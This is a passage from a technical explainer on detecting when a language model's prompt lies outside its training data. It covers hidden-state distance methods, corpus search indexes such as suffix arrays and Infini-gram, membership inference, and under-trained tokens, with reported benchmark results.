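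This method applies the likelihood ratio to hidden states instead of text, and it has a similar weakness. The prompt with the strange punctuation now gets the same score as a prompt at the mean, so text that is odd by any standard can score as familiar.

### A summariser and a translator

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested both distances in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. Their models were encoder-decoder Transformers, in which an encoder processes the input and a decoder generates the output. Each example therefore has two vectors, the average of the encoder's final-layer hidden states and the average of the decoder's.

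The summariser was PEGASUS, fine-tuned on BBC articles with short summaries. For inputs, they fitted the reference Gaussian to 10,000 of these articles and the background Gaussian to 10,000 documents from C4, a large web corpus. For outputs, they fitted the reference Gaussian to the human-written summaries and the background Gaussian to the model's own summaries of the C4 documents, so nobody had to write summaries of web pages. They also expected the model's mistakes on unfamiliar documents to increase the contrast with good summaries.

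The table shows some of the AUROCs. The first two collections are near OOD, since they also contain news, and the last two are far OOD.

| Documents | Output perplexity | Distance, inputs | Relative, inputs | Distance, outputs | Relative, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| 38 other news publishers | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
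| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

The summariser's perplexity did worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles, because it tended to be lower for them than for BBC articles. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". Such a stock sentence probably has a low perplexity, but its hidden states needn't resemble those of a real summary. Ren, Luo and colleagues suggest that output distances worked so well here because of irrelevant or repetitive summaries.

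They also trained a logistic regression to separate the reference vectors from the background vectors. It reached 0.997 on the CNN and Daily Mail inputs, far higher than the relative distance. However, it gave near and far OOD documents similar scores, whereas the relative distance scores for the other publishers' news fell between those for the BBC articles and those for the dialogues.

The translator was a smaller Transformer trained on English–French data from a 2015 translation workshop. In this experiment, the relative distance mostly did better on inputs than on outputs, while the plain distance mostly did better on outputs.

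| English text | Output perplexity | Distance, inputs | Relative, inputs | Logistic regression, inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News test set, 2014 | 0.570 | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.864 |
| Reddit comments | 0.633 | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.963 |
| Film and TV subtitles | 0.359 | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.950 |
| Information technology | 0.343 | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.928 |
| The Koran | 0.657 | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.963 |
| Medicine | 0.363 | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.813 |
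| Law | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.485 |

Subtracting the background helped on every collection except the legal one, where the AUROC fell to 0.389. By this measure, legal sentences were more often than not closer to the training data than held-out sentences from the translator's own domain were. Ren, Luo and colleagues suggest that overlapping vocabulary is the reason. In a sample of the legal text, 48.8% of the distinct words also occurred in the training data, the highest share among the sampled test sets.

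It isn't clear that this was a mistake. The translator also did especially well on legal text, so its training data may have prepared it for such sentences. Labeling them OOD doesn't make them underdetermined. The result recurred in *AP-OOD*, where Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) trained their own translator on the same data and the relative distance scored 0.301 on legal inputs.

### Weighting tokens instead of averaging them

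Hofmann and colleagues changed the pooling step. They show the problem with averaging through a hypothetical example of two-token texts. In-distribution texts have one hidden state near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while OOD texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

Their method, attention pooling, gives the tokens unequal weights. It learns a query vector w and weights each hidden state z in proportion to exp(β · wᵀz), so that tokens matching the query count for more. The distance from a text to the reference corpus is then

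d² = Σ (wⱼᵀ z̄ⱼ − wⱼᵀ μⱼ)²

where the sum runs over several queries, z̄ⱼ is the text pooled with query wⱼ, and μⱼ is the whole reference corpus pooled with the same query. With β = 0 all tokens count equally. If there are also as many queries as features, the formula gives the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

With the query (1, 1) and β = 1, the (1, 1) token in an in-distribution text from the illustration gets 98% of the weight, so wᵀz̄ is 1.93. The reference corpus has the same value, so the distance is zero. In an OOD text, neither token matches the query, so both get equal weight, wᵀz̄ is 0, and the squared distance is 3.7.

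Training adjusts the queries to keep the reference texts close to the corpus average, and a second loss term stops the queries from shrinking to zero. The language model doesn't change. For a batch of 32 documents, the extra computation takes about 7 milliseconds, compared with 28 milliseconds for the encoder and nearly 35 seconds for writing the summaries.

On the BBC summariser's inputs, attention pooling raised the AUROC for CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.690 to 0.975. Hofmann and colleagues also set the threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution texts. Attention pooling then accepted 4.7% of OOD texts, averaged over four collections, compared with 39.7% for the Mahalanobis distance and 27.8% for the best competing method. The gain was much smaller for the translator, where attention pooling on output vectors accepted 70% of OOD sentences, compared with 77% for perplexity.

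Hofmann and colleagues also ran the experiment with the small Pythia model whose perplexity results appeared earlier. This test is closer to the problem of detecting unfamiliar prompts, because the model has no separate encoder and the reference data are its own pretraining corpus, the Pile. The table includes the distances.

| Collection | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Attention pooling |
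|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.393 | 0.880 |
| Companies' annual reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.594 | 0.681 |
| Articles on long COVID | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.706 | 0.918 |
| Clinical notes | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.756 | 0.864 |
| Twitter posts | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.991 |
| Mean | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.653 | 0.867 |

Mahalanobis distance did worse than perplexity on average, the reverse of the result for the summariser. Attention pooling had the highest mean, but the threshold that accepted 95% of the Pile also accepted 56% of the OOD texts.

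Hofmann and colleagues call these results unsupervised because the queries train only on reference texts. However, they chose β and the number of queries for this training by testing candidate detectors on outlier texts. The choice of β can matter. In one set of summariser runs, the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail inputs was 0.978 with β = 0.25 and 0.843 with β = 2.

Attention pooling could give most of the weight to the date on the 2031 page only if one of the queries responded to dates, and nothing in the training encourages that. When Hofmann and colleagues looked at which tokens received the weight in unfamiliar summaries, they found it hard to trace a high score to any one token or small group of tokens.

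### Neighbours instead of a Gaussian

Ganguly and colleagues replaced both the source of the vectors and the Gaussian. Their system, T3, screens prompts for safety using three separate sentence encoders, small models trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. An operator can therefore use it to guard a model whose hidden states are inaccessible, but T3's scores contain no information about what that model has learned.

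T3 draws a ball around each reference text, just large enough to contain the text's k nearest neighbours in the reference set. It records whether the prompt falls in any of these balls, and in how many. For example, if the reference texts lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and k is 1, every ball has a radius of 1, so a prompt at 2.5 falls in one ball and a prompt at 5 falls in none. T3 also draws a ball around the prompt, sized by its nearest neighbours among the other test prompts, and records whether it contains any reference texts and what share of them it contains. The score therefore depends partly on the other prompts in the batch.

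The three encoders give twelve such features. T3 fits a density model to the features of about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public collections of instructions to chatbots. It then flags prompts with unusual features.

On OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, T3 had an AUROC of 0.994. At the threshold that caught 95% of the offensive posts, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts. Ganguly and colleagues call this a 37-fold improvement on the best baseline, based on a comparison with DuoGuard, a model trained to recognise harmful text, which flagged 75.2%. But in the same table, Perspective API, a commercial service for rating comments, had a lower rate than DuoGuard, at 51.7%. Perspective API came much closer to T3 on another collection of hate speech (10.7%, against 3.5% for T3), and it did better than T3 on Civil Comments (14.1% against 17.2%).

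T3 did worse on some collections of harmful requests. With one density model, its AUROC was 0.608 on BeaverTails and 0.580 on XSTest; with the other, it was 0.728 and 0.679. DuoGuard scored 0.853 and 0.842. A likely reason is that the harmless reference texts are instructions to a chatbot, so a plainly worded harmful question differs from them only in content, whereas an insulting social media post also differs in genre. If so, T3 has the same difficulty with semantic shifts as perplexity did in the 2021 comparison of text classifiers.

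Ganguly and colleagues applied relative Mahalanobis distance to one encoder's vectors as a baseline. It scored between 0.55 and 0.66 on the six toxicity collections and below 0.5 on all six collections of attacks and harmful requests. The method evidently doesn't work as well with every encoder and kind of text as it did with the summariser.

Even a perfect safety filter of this kind would not detect underdetermined prompts. A web corpus contains many insults, so a model trained on it may predict accurately how they continue.

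### Distance to the edge of a decision

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, use the weights of the model's output layer instead of reference texts. They argue that the statistics of a large model's training data are impractical to estimate, because many corpora are secret, all are enormous, and a small sample may be biased.

The output layer gives each token v a score by multiplying the last hidden state z by a weight vector w(v) and adding a constant b(v). For most current models the constant is zero, as in the Llama model that they tested first. The set of hidden states at which two tokens have equal scores forms a boundary, and the distance from z to the boundary between the top token A and an alternative B is

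D = | (w(A) − w(B))ᵀ z + b(A) − b(B) | / ‖w(A) − w(B)‖

The detector divides this distance by the length of z − μ, where μ is the mean hidden state in training. It then averages the result over the k most likely alternatives and over all tokens in the answer. It treats a low average as a sign of a wrong answer. A simpler score, called proximity, projects the top token's weight vector onto the direction of z − μ.

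For μ they use the point where the scores of all tokens vary least, which can be computed from the weights. If there are no constants, this point is the origin. The table applies both scores to a model with two tokens and the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Hidden state | Probability of A | Proximity | Relative distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| (2, 1.8) | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
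| (30, 10) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The numerator of D is the difference between the two tokens' scores, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The boundary distance therefore measures how confidently the model chose each token, rescaled so that the length of the hidden state doesn't matter. If training had produced a confident continuing-world predictor, its continuation of the 2031 page would lie far from any boundary.

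The scores detected wrong answers somewhat better than perplexity. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and with k chosen on separate questions, the boundary distance had an AUROC of 0.692 on multiple-choice commonsense questions, 0.764 on school mathematics and 0.762 on algebra. Perplexity had 0.632, 0.696 and 0.729. The advantage was similar or larger for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and the extra computation took under a millisecond per token. Liu and colleagues say the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long.

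Setting μ to the origin also gave a better proximity score than estimating the mean from data (0.661 against 0.628). But the estimate used training questions from the same commonsense test, so the comparison doesn't show how well the pretraining corpus's real mean would work.

### Distance and the two kinds of uncertainty

Ren, Luo and colleagues use perplexity to estimate aleatoric uncertainty and distance to estimate epistemic uncertainty, following earlier work on classifiers. This is a reasonable first guess, since distance doesn't increase merely because many continuations are possible. But these measures fit the definitions only loosely. A repeating string of forty random letters would probably lie far from any reference text, even though the training data are enough to predict how it continues. A line about a pewter jug at auction would lie close to other auction records, but the training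 data contain little information about the jug's price.

Hofmann and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why perplexity competes well with distances in translation but not in summarisation. A source sentence has few good translations, so there is little aleatoric uncertainty and a high perplexity suggests that something is wrong. An article has many good summaries, so perplexity can be high even when nothing is wrong. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the difference between two translation models with the same training data. On information technology, perplexity scored 0.913 for Hofmann and colleagues' model and only 0.343 for the 2022 model. The 2022 model was trained for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues' for 100,000, and this or some other difference between the models evidently mattered more than the task.

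A more direct approach trains a probe, a small classifier on the hidden states, to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. The difficulty is finding labels. One possible source is a larger model trained on the same corpus:

1. Collect positions where the small model spreads its probability widely.
2. Label a position epistemic if the larger model is confident there, and aleatoric if it is also unsure.
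3. Train the probe to predict the label from the small model's hidden state.

The labels are based on the assumption that if a larger model can predict the next token, the small model's uncertainty came from its own limits. After training, the probe needs only the small model. However, the labels reflect only what a model would learn from being larger, and neither model has seen news from 2031. If the larger model is confidently wrong about a page of that news, the probe learns from a wrong label. If the larger model is unsure, it labels the page as if several continuations were possible.

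In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' study of ensembles, linear probes predicted a model's errors much worse than disagreement between models did. This is only weak evidence against probes in general, because those probes seem to have overfitted and predicting the size of an error is harder than sorting positions into two classes.

### Nudging the input

A LessWrong post titled *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution* proposes a method that needs no reference texts, labels or training. It changes the input slightly and measures the cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after the change. The method treats low similarity as a sign that the input is familiar. The author argues that a model devotes more of its representation space to inputs that matter for its task and maps the rest to a small region, where a slight change to the input has little effect on the hidden state.

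The author demonstrated the method on an image model, using photographs scribbled on in an editing program as the unfamiliar inputs. One reader thought the scores for four images differed too little to be impressive, and objected that a model may respond strongly to some familiar inputs and weakly to others, which would make the measure unreliable. The author replied with the argument about squeezing and mentioned that another user had reproduced the results in language models. When another reader listed existing papers on the problem, the author answered that they either required a dataset or relied on a classifier's confidence.

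The objection about uneven sensitivity seems right for text. Changing "347 + 586 =" to "347 plus 586 =" should have little effect on a model that has learned to add, because the answer is the same. Weak sensitivity then reflects what the model has learned. Liu and colleagues also report from earlier work that wrong answers are more sensitive than right ones to noise added in a model's middle layers. They measured changes in the output to detect wrong answers, so the two findings can both be true, but they make it hard to assume that high sensitivity always means the same thing.

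### Missing features and irrelevant ones

All distance methods depend on what the hidden states represent. Li and colleagues use image classifiers to describe two ways this dependence can make the methods fail.

Training doesn't push a classifier to learn features that don't help with its task. In one experiment, Mahalanobis distance was used to detect dogs with a small network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and the AUROC was 0.537. Telling a cat from a truck doesn't require the features that tell a cat from a dog, so the network's vectors for cats and dogs overlapped, and no distance measure can separate vectors that coincide. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on vectors of both in-distribution and OOD images from four ImageNet networks, and even this classifier couldn't fully separate the more difficult OOD collections from the in-distribution images.

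The hidden states may also contain many irrelevant differences alongside the relevant one. For the ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the combined in-distribution and OOD vectors and kept between 32 and 256 of them, choosing the number that worked best. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average. But choosing the directions required the OOD images, and the best choice for one OOD collection made detection worse on others.

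The 2031 page shows how strong this effect can be. Its two relevant features gave a distance of 80. PEGASUS has 1,024 features, and if the others vary independently with a Gaussian distribution, they add about 1,022 on average, for a total of about 1,102. A threshold that flags 5% of the reference texts lies at about 1,100, so the detector would flag such a page only about half the time. With 32 features, the page would score about 110 against a 5% threshold of 46, and the detector would nearly always flag it.

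Both failures probably occur with text too. On the 4chan posts, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.353 and attention pooling scored 0.880 using hidden states from the same model. The hidden states must therefore have contained the difference, and the averaging and fixed distance formula obscured it. Even logistic regression couldn't distinguish the legal sentences from the translator's own domain. The translator may never have learned the relevant features, or the regression's outlier examples, which came from the web at large, may not have shown what is distinctive about legal text. A classifier trained on legal sentences themselves, like the one Li and colleagues used for images, would help settle the question.

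Li and colleagues say that relative Mahalanobis distance doesn't solve the problem of irrelevant features because it uses only in-distribution data. That criticism applies to the version for classifiers, which takes its background from the training classes. The version for summaries and translations takes its background from other text, which provides some information about which features matter if that text resembles the OOD text.

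### Reference texts for a model trained on the web

A general-purpose model has no reference set as obvious as the BBC articles were for a model fine-tuned to summarise them. Hofmann and colleagues list several obstacles besides secrecy. The training data are so broad that text clearly outside them is hard to find. Developers also train a model in several phases on different data, so it is unclear which phase should define what is familiar.

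If the reference is a sample of the pretraining corpus, a single Gaussian describes it badly. Suppose half of the texts are code, with values around −5 on some feature, and half are prose, with values around 5. If each group has a standard deviation of 1, the overall mean is 0 and the variance is 26. A text at 0 resembles neither group, but its Mahalanobis distance is 0, lower than the average of about 1 for the reference texts. This may partly explain why the method did poorly with the Pile. A nearest-neighbour distance doesn't assume a single cluster, yet it did slightly worse on average, so the shape of the reference distribution can't be the whole problem.

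An operator could instead use ordinary prompts as the reference, as T3 does with harmless instructions. This takes far less data. Ganguly and colleagues report AUROCs of around 0.90 from 1,000 reference texts. But the detector then flags requests that are unusual for a chatbot, not necessarily those outside the training support. For example, it might flag a user's Latin passage even if the training corpus contains a lot of Latin.

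Examples of the unfamiliar text can help more than a better reference. When Hofmann and colleagues added 10,000 web texts as outliers, the share of OOD documents that passed the summariser's detector fell from 4.7% to 0.1%. For late-dated news, a developer could change the dates on existing pages to 2031 and train the detector on those pages. This would probably work, but someone would again have to suspect the date in advance.

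The size of the reference sample is another limitation. Suppose a corpus has ten billion documents and one in a million is a server log. The corpus then contains 10,000 logs, which may be plenty to learn from. But a reference sample of 100,000 documents, the number Hofmann and colleagues used, would contain no logs about 90% of the time. A distance computed from that sample can't distinguish text that is rare in the corpus from text that is missing from it. Telling them apart requires searching the corpus itself.

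## Looking the prompt up in the training data

When a model's training corpus is public, anyone can search all of it instead of relying on a sample. Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so search tools build an index once and use it to answer each query quickly.

### How an index counts a phrase

The usual index is a suffix array. A suffix is all the text from some position to the end, so a corpus has one suffix per position. The array sorts the suffixes alphabetically and lists their starting positions. The table below shows the array for the string "banana". Its last column is for the second kind of index, described later.

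| Row | Suffix | Starts at letter | Letter before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 | n |
| 2 | ana | 4 | n |
| 3 | anana | 2 | b |
| 4 | banana | 1 | none |
| 5 | na | 5 | a |
| 6 | nana | 3 | a |

The list is alphabetical, so all the suffixes that begin with "ana" are next to each other. To count them, the program finds the first and last, which here are rows 2 and 3, so the count is two. It finds each one by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating. With a trillion positions, each search takes about 40 steps.

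In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays over tokens for four public corpora, including the Pile and the 1.4-trillion-token RedPajama. The RedPajama index takes up about 10 terabytes. Counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common it is.

An FM-index needs less storage. It keeps the last column of the table in compressed form and only a fraction of the starting positions, and it reads the query backwards:

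1. Three suffixes begin with "a" (rows 1 to 3).
2. The letters before them are n, n and b, so "na" occurs twice (rows 5 and 6).
3. The letters before those two are both a, so "ana" occurs twice (rows 2 and 3).

*INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this method to index 46 terabytes of text, including the Pile and three months of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The index is 0.44 times the size of the text, but searches are slower. On the largest corpus, counting a 10-byte string takes 0.4 seconds and counting a 1,000-byte string takes 25 seconds.

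A count reflects a particular model's training data only if its developers released the corpus, as they did for Pythia, OLMo and RedPajama-INCITE. Even then, the index may be incomplete. For example, the OLMo-2 models finish pretraining on a separate mixture of text that the public index doesn't cover.

### Counting the phrases in a question

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether such counts help predict wrong answers. They built a suffix array over 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama, leaving out its books for copyright reasons, and used the 3- and 7-billion-parameter RedPajama-INCITE models. For each question, they used the array to count occurrences of every sequence of one to five tokens.

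One of their examples is the question "Published on Feb 21, 1848, which two authors were responsible for the Communist ..." The table shows the counts for five of the question's three-token sequences. The tokenizer splits "Manifesto" into three tokens, so the word is a three-token sequence by itself.

| Sequence | In Wikipedia | In all subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Published on Feb | 0 | 12,812 |
| on Feb 21 | 15 | 28,923 |
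| 21, 1848 | 96 | 4,649 |
| for the Communist | 934 | 56,306 |
| Manifesto | 18,970 | 1,616,091 |

Their first score is the average count, which is about 344,000 for these five sequences. "Manifesto" contributes 94% of it. If "21, 1848" had never occurred, the average would be 0.3% lower, so a missing phrase barely changes this score, much as the date barely changed the perplexity of the 2031 page.

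The second score uses the counts as an n-gram model. For each sequence of n tokens, it computes

log [ (count of all n tokens + ε) / (count of the first n − 1 tokens + ε) ]

with ε = 10⁻⁸, and averages the results. If the first three tokens occur 1,000 times but the fourth never follows them, the result is −25.3. If the first three tokens never occur either, the ratio is ε/ε and the result is 0, the same as for a continuation that always follows. As printed, then, the formula treats a wholly unseen sequence as perfectly familiar. This may be part of the reason why five-token sequences did worse than shorter ones, which Zhang, Gotti and colleagues attribute to sparse counts.

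The study used three question sets. TriviaQA and NQ-Open ask for facts without providing a source, while CoQA supplies a passage that usually contains the answer. AUROC measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Prompt counts had an AUROC of about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open but no measurable relation to correctness on CoQA, which makes sense when the passage provides the answer. The log probability the model assigned to its own answer did better on all three sets.

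The answer's own frequency in the corpus was also informative. On CoQA, it was a strong sign of correctness when only an exact match counted as right, but on the other two datasets, very common answers were often wrong.

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues then trained classifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table shows the accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model, first with only the log probability of the answer and then with extra features. The last three columns are for small decision trees.

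| Questions | Log probability, threshold | Log probability, tree | With average counts | With n-gram scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 | 0.773 | 0.781 | 0.772 |
| NQ-Open | 0.642 | 0.588 | 0.727 | 0.552 |
| CoQA | 0.697 | 0.712 | 0.728 | 0.712 |

Average counts bring modest gains except on NQ-Open, where the larger gain should be read with caution. The improvement there is 0.139 over a tree that uses only the log probability, but 0.085 over a simple threshold, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.126 across five runs. The extra features also included the log probability of the prompt, so the counts may not explain the whole gain. When Zhang, Gotti and colleagues examined one tree for NQ-Open, they found that it had used the counts of the answers' tokens to isolate 57 wrong outputs. The examples they give from this group consist only of "Q:", where the model began a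 new question instead of answering. Checking the output's format would catch those without a corpus.

Counts may be more useful for comparing whole corpora. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained 3.36-billion-parameter models on three web corpora. On all eight benchmarks shown for these models, accuracy was higher when the corpus's word frequencies were closer to the benchmark's. Nearly all the benchmark words occurred in every corpus, so checking only for their presence would have shown almost no difference between the corpora.

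### What a count of zero leaves open

Short, ordinary phrases are often missing from even a very large corpus. In NQ-Open, 21% of the four-token sequences and 44% of the five-token ones never occur in the 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama. One missing phrase is "asked king to send him". A model can continue it by combining what it has learned about kings, requests and English grammar, just as it can continue "347 + 586 =" without having seen that sum. The corpus may also contain the same request in other words, which an exact search won't find.

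An exact search can miss text that is in the corpus. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) looked up sentences from famous novels and noted that an exact count is a lower bound. A copy with a curly quotation mark or a different line break has different tokens, so the search misses it. A 140-word paragraph typically has a count of zero, even though the corpus contains many copies of the book. A search service that is down can also appear to return zero, so Nik Khah began each batch with a phrase known to be present, "It is a truth universally acknowledged", and rejected the batch if that phrase had a count of zero.

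A zero also doesn't mean that the model will predict the text badly. In one of Nik Khah's samples, the index returned zero for 13 sentences from the middle of these novels. OLMo-2 1B had a median loss of 3.64 nats per token on them, compared with 4.23 on the sentences that the index did find. Thirteen sentences are too few to establish a difference, but they provide no evidence that sentences missing from the index are harder to predict.

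### What a high count leaves open

A prompt can occur in the corpus without a usable continuation. Xu and colleagues found this when they searched web text for benchmark questions. They classed a question as contaminated if at least 80% of its 50-character substrings occurred in the corpus, then used a language model to examine a passage around one of the matches. In Common Crawl pages from early 2025, 30% of the contaminated questions appeared without an answer. Some matches were accidental, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?" in the middle of an unrelated dialogue. Each passage was only about 850 characters long, so an answer may have come later on some of the pages.

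Looking at what followed the phrase is more informative. The ∞-gram model by Liu, Min and colleagues finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus, then counts the tokens that came next. They tested it on the Pile's validation set after removing training documents that overlapped too much with it. The median match was six tokens long. The model gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, and in more than 75% when the match was at least 15 tokens long.

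When only one token followed the matched text in the corpus, that token was correct 75% of the time. That continuation may come from a single document, as the pewter jug's price did. Still, a long match with consistent continuations is better evidence of training support than counts of the prompt's individual words in the corpus.

No simple count reliably shows that the news page dated 2031 is outside the training support. The whole page has a count of zero, but so would an unseen page from 2019. The 2031 page's short phrases are nearly all common. The year occurs in novels, and in a real corpus it would also occur in population forecasts and bond repayment dates, so a positive count for "2031" wouldn't mean that the corpus contained news from that year.

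The ∞-gram model's prediction would depend on where the prompt stops. If it stops right after "14 March 2031", the longest match would probably come from a novel, so the model would continue like the fiction predictor. If it stops a few sentences into the story, the longest match would be an ordinary phrase about bus fares with no date in it, so the model would continue like the continuing-world predictor. Neither lookup would show that the date and the text after it point to different continuations.

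The index by Liu, Min and colleagues can also find documents that contain several phrases. In the invented corpus, a search for the newspaper's standard header together with "2019" would return many pages, but the same header with "2031" would return none. Someone has to know which two phrases to try to find the missing combination this way. Trying every pair wouldn't work, because a 200-token page has 19,900 pairs of positions, and most pairs of rare words, such as a reporter's surname and a street name, never occur together in the corpus either.

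### Membership is a different question

Membership inference tries to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data, usually from the model's loss on it, because training lowers the loss on the texts it uses. Researchers study it because it matters for privacy, copyright and benchmark contamination. Membership inference differs from detecting support, as the examples of the unseen sum and the pewter jug show.

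Most researchers testing membership inference have had to guess which texts were in the training data. Nik Khah instead used exact counts from the public indexes for OLMo-2 and Pythia. The main sample contains 747 sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six novels, and a second contains twelve famous lines, including the openings of novels. Most non-members are sentences from the same books that have a count of zero after one word is changed, such as "house" to "cottage".

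The table shows how well OLMo-2 1B's loss separated members from non-members. The first three rows use 162 of the sentences from the novels.

| Members | Copies in the corpus | Non-members | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 1 to 9 | Mostly one-word changes | 0.66 |
| Ordinary sentences | 10 to 99 | Mostly one-word changes | 0.59 |
| Ordinary sentences | 100 to 999 | Mostly one-word changes | 0.57 |
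| Famous lines | Median of 1,192 | One-word changes | 0.83 |
| Famous lines | Median of 1,192 | New modern sentences | 0.94 |

The ordinary sentences were no easier to detect with a hundred times as many copies. The last two rows have the same members, so the higher AUROC comes entirely from the choice of non-members, although the two AUROC intervals overlap.

Changing even one word biases the comparison. The original sentence had a lower loss than its altered version in more than 90% of pairs, by a median of about 0.4 nats per token. For ordinary sentences, the gap was the same, within noise, whether the original occurred once or hundreds of times in the training data. Nik Khah concludes that the gap reflects the writer's better choice of word rather than the model's memory of the sentence.

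Nik Khah controlled for differences between sentences by comparing the losses of an OLMo-2 model and a Pythia model on the same sentence. If exposure matters, the model whose corpus contains more copies of the sentence should have the relatively lower loss. Among sentences from the same book, the rank correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in loss was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters and −0.07 for those with about 13 billion, where −1 would be a perfect relation. Exposure therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the loss difference.

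The effect is stronger for the famous lines, but they are common in both corpora, so this comparison can't separate the effect of exposure from other things that make a famous line predictable. The study covers only English literary prose and small or medium-sized models. There were signs that memorisation of the famous lines had begun to affect the results at 13 billion parameters, and larger models may memorise more.

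This result is discouraging for membership inference but less so for support detection, because a model that has learned to predict nineteenth-century prose should do about as well on a sentence it has seen once as on a similar new one. But it means that a low loss can't replace a corpus search when the corpus is secret, and that a method that does well on membership inference may have learned to recognise a text's fame or style instead.

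### Tokens that the model never saw

One kind of absence, that of a single token, can be detected without the corpus. Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary before training the model, often from different text, so some of its entries occur rarely or never in the model's training data. A well-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space, a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes how to find such under-trained tokens from the model's weights.

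Each token has an input vector, which represents it in a prompt, and an output vector, which the model uses to score it as a possible continuation. In many models the two are separate, so training changes an input vector only when its token occurs, apart from weight decay, a common setting that gradually shrinks the weights whether or not the token occurs. An unusually short input vector therefore suggests that the token was rare in the training data or absent from it.

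When the two vectors are the same, Land and Bartolo use a different sign. At every step, training lowers the scores of tokens that didn't come next. A token that never comes next receives only these downward adjustments, so the vectors of unused tokens end up pointing in similar directions. Let u be the average vector of some tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders. The score for a token with vector e is its cosine distance from u:

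1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

A score near zero suggests that the token is under-trained. *MUTANT* (2025) gets a reliable reference by adding dummy vocabulary tokens that never occur in the training data.

Land and Bartolo then check the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with prompts that would normally make the model repeat the token. They confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1%. On OLMo v1.7 7B, whose training counts are available, the scores correlated strongly with how often each token appeared in the training data. When they ran the check on 49,575 tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of these were among the most suspicious 2%. Across the models they tested, confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

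A model has far fewer under-trained tokens when its tokenizer was trained on the same data as the model. Pythia 6.7B, whose tokenizer and model were both trained on the Pile, had only 14 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo, which uses essentially the same tokenizer but was trained on a different corpus, had more than ten times as many. In code models, under-trained tokens can come from individual projects. According to *From Where Words Come* (2026), 44% of those in StarCoder2 3B are variable names or parts of them.

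An unseen token resembles the unused feature in Young's linear example, where the second weight kept its random starting value because no training example involved it. Without weight decay, separately trained models would keep different starting vectors for the token and might predict different continuations. With enough weight decay, the vector would shrink towards zero in every model, so an ensemble's predictions might agree even though none of its models saw the token in training.

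A token can be missing from the training data even when the word it spells is not. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome", the name of an icon library. The model described a game about building forts when it received the word as a single token, but replacing that token with several familiar ones that spell the same string led it to describe the icon library. Across ten models, such replacements repaired 85% of the tokens that had caused errors. The training data evidently supported many of these strings when they were split into different tokens.

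Their method finds faulty tokens by asking the model to repeat each one, spell it and count its characters. This flags 17% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary and 12% of Qwen3.8-27B's, far more than Land and Bartolo's method typically finds. A model may fail to count the letters in a token that appeared millions of times in its training data, so these failures don't show that a token was absent from that data.

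An operator can compile a list of under-trained tokens once per model and flag any prompt that contains one. This check takes little computation, but it won't flag the 2031 page because all of the page's tokens are common.

### Searching by meaning

Newer search tools relax the requirement of an exact match. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, represent each word by a vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors, and look for phrases whose words are similar to those of the query. For "olympics gold medal", the search goes as follows:

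1. List the words similar to "olympics" and keep those that occur in the corpus.
2. Extend each with words similar to "gold" and keep only the two-word phrases that occur.
3. Extend these with words similar to "medal" and again keep only those that occur.

The search also allows for inserted and missing words. It discards most word combinations early because they don't appear in the corpus. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches finish within 0.28 seconds. Yoneda and colleagues report that the method finds copies of benchmark questions that exact search misses.

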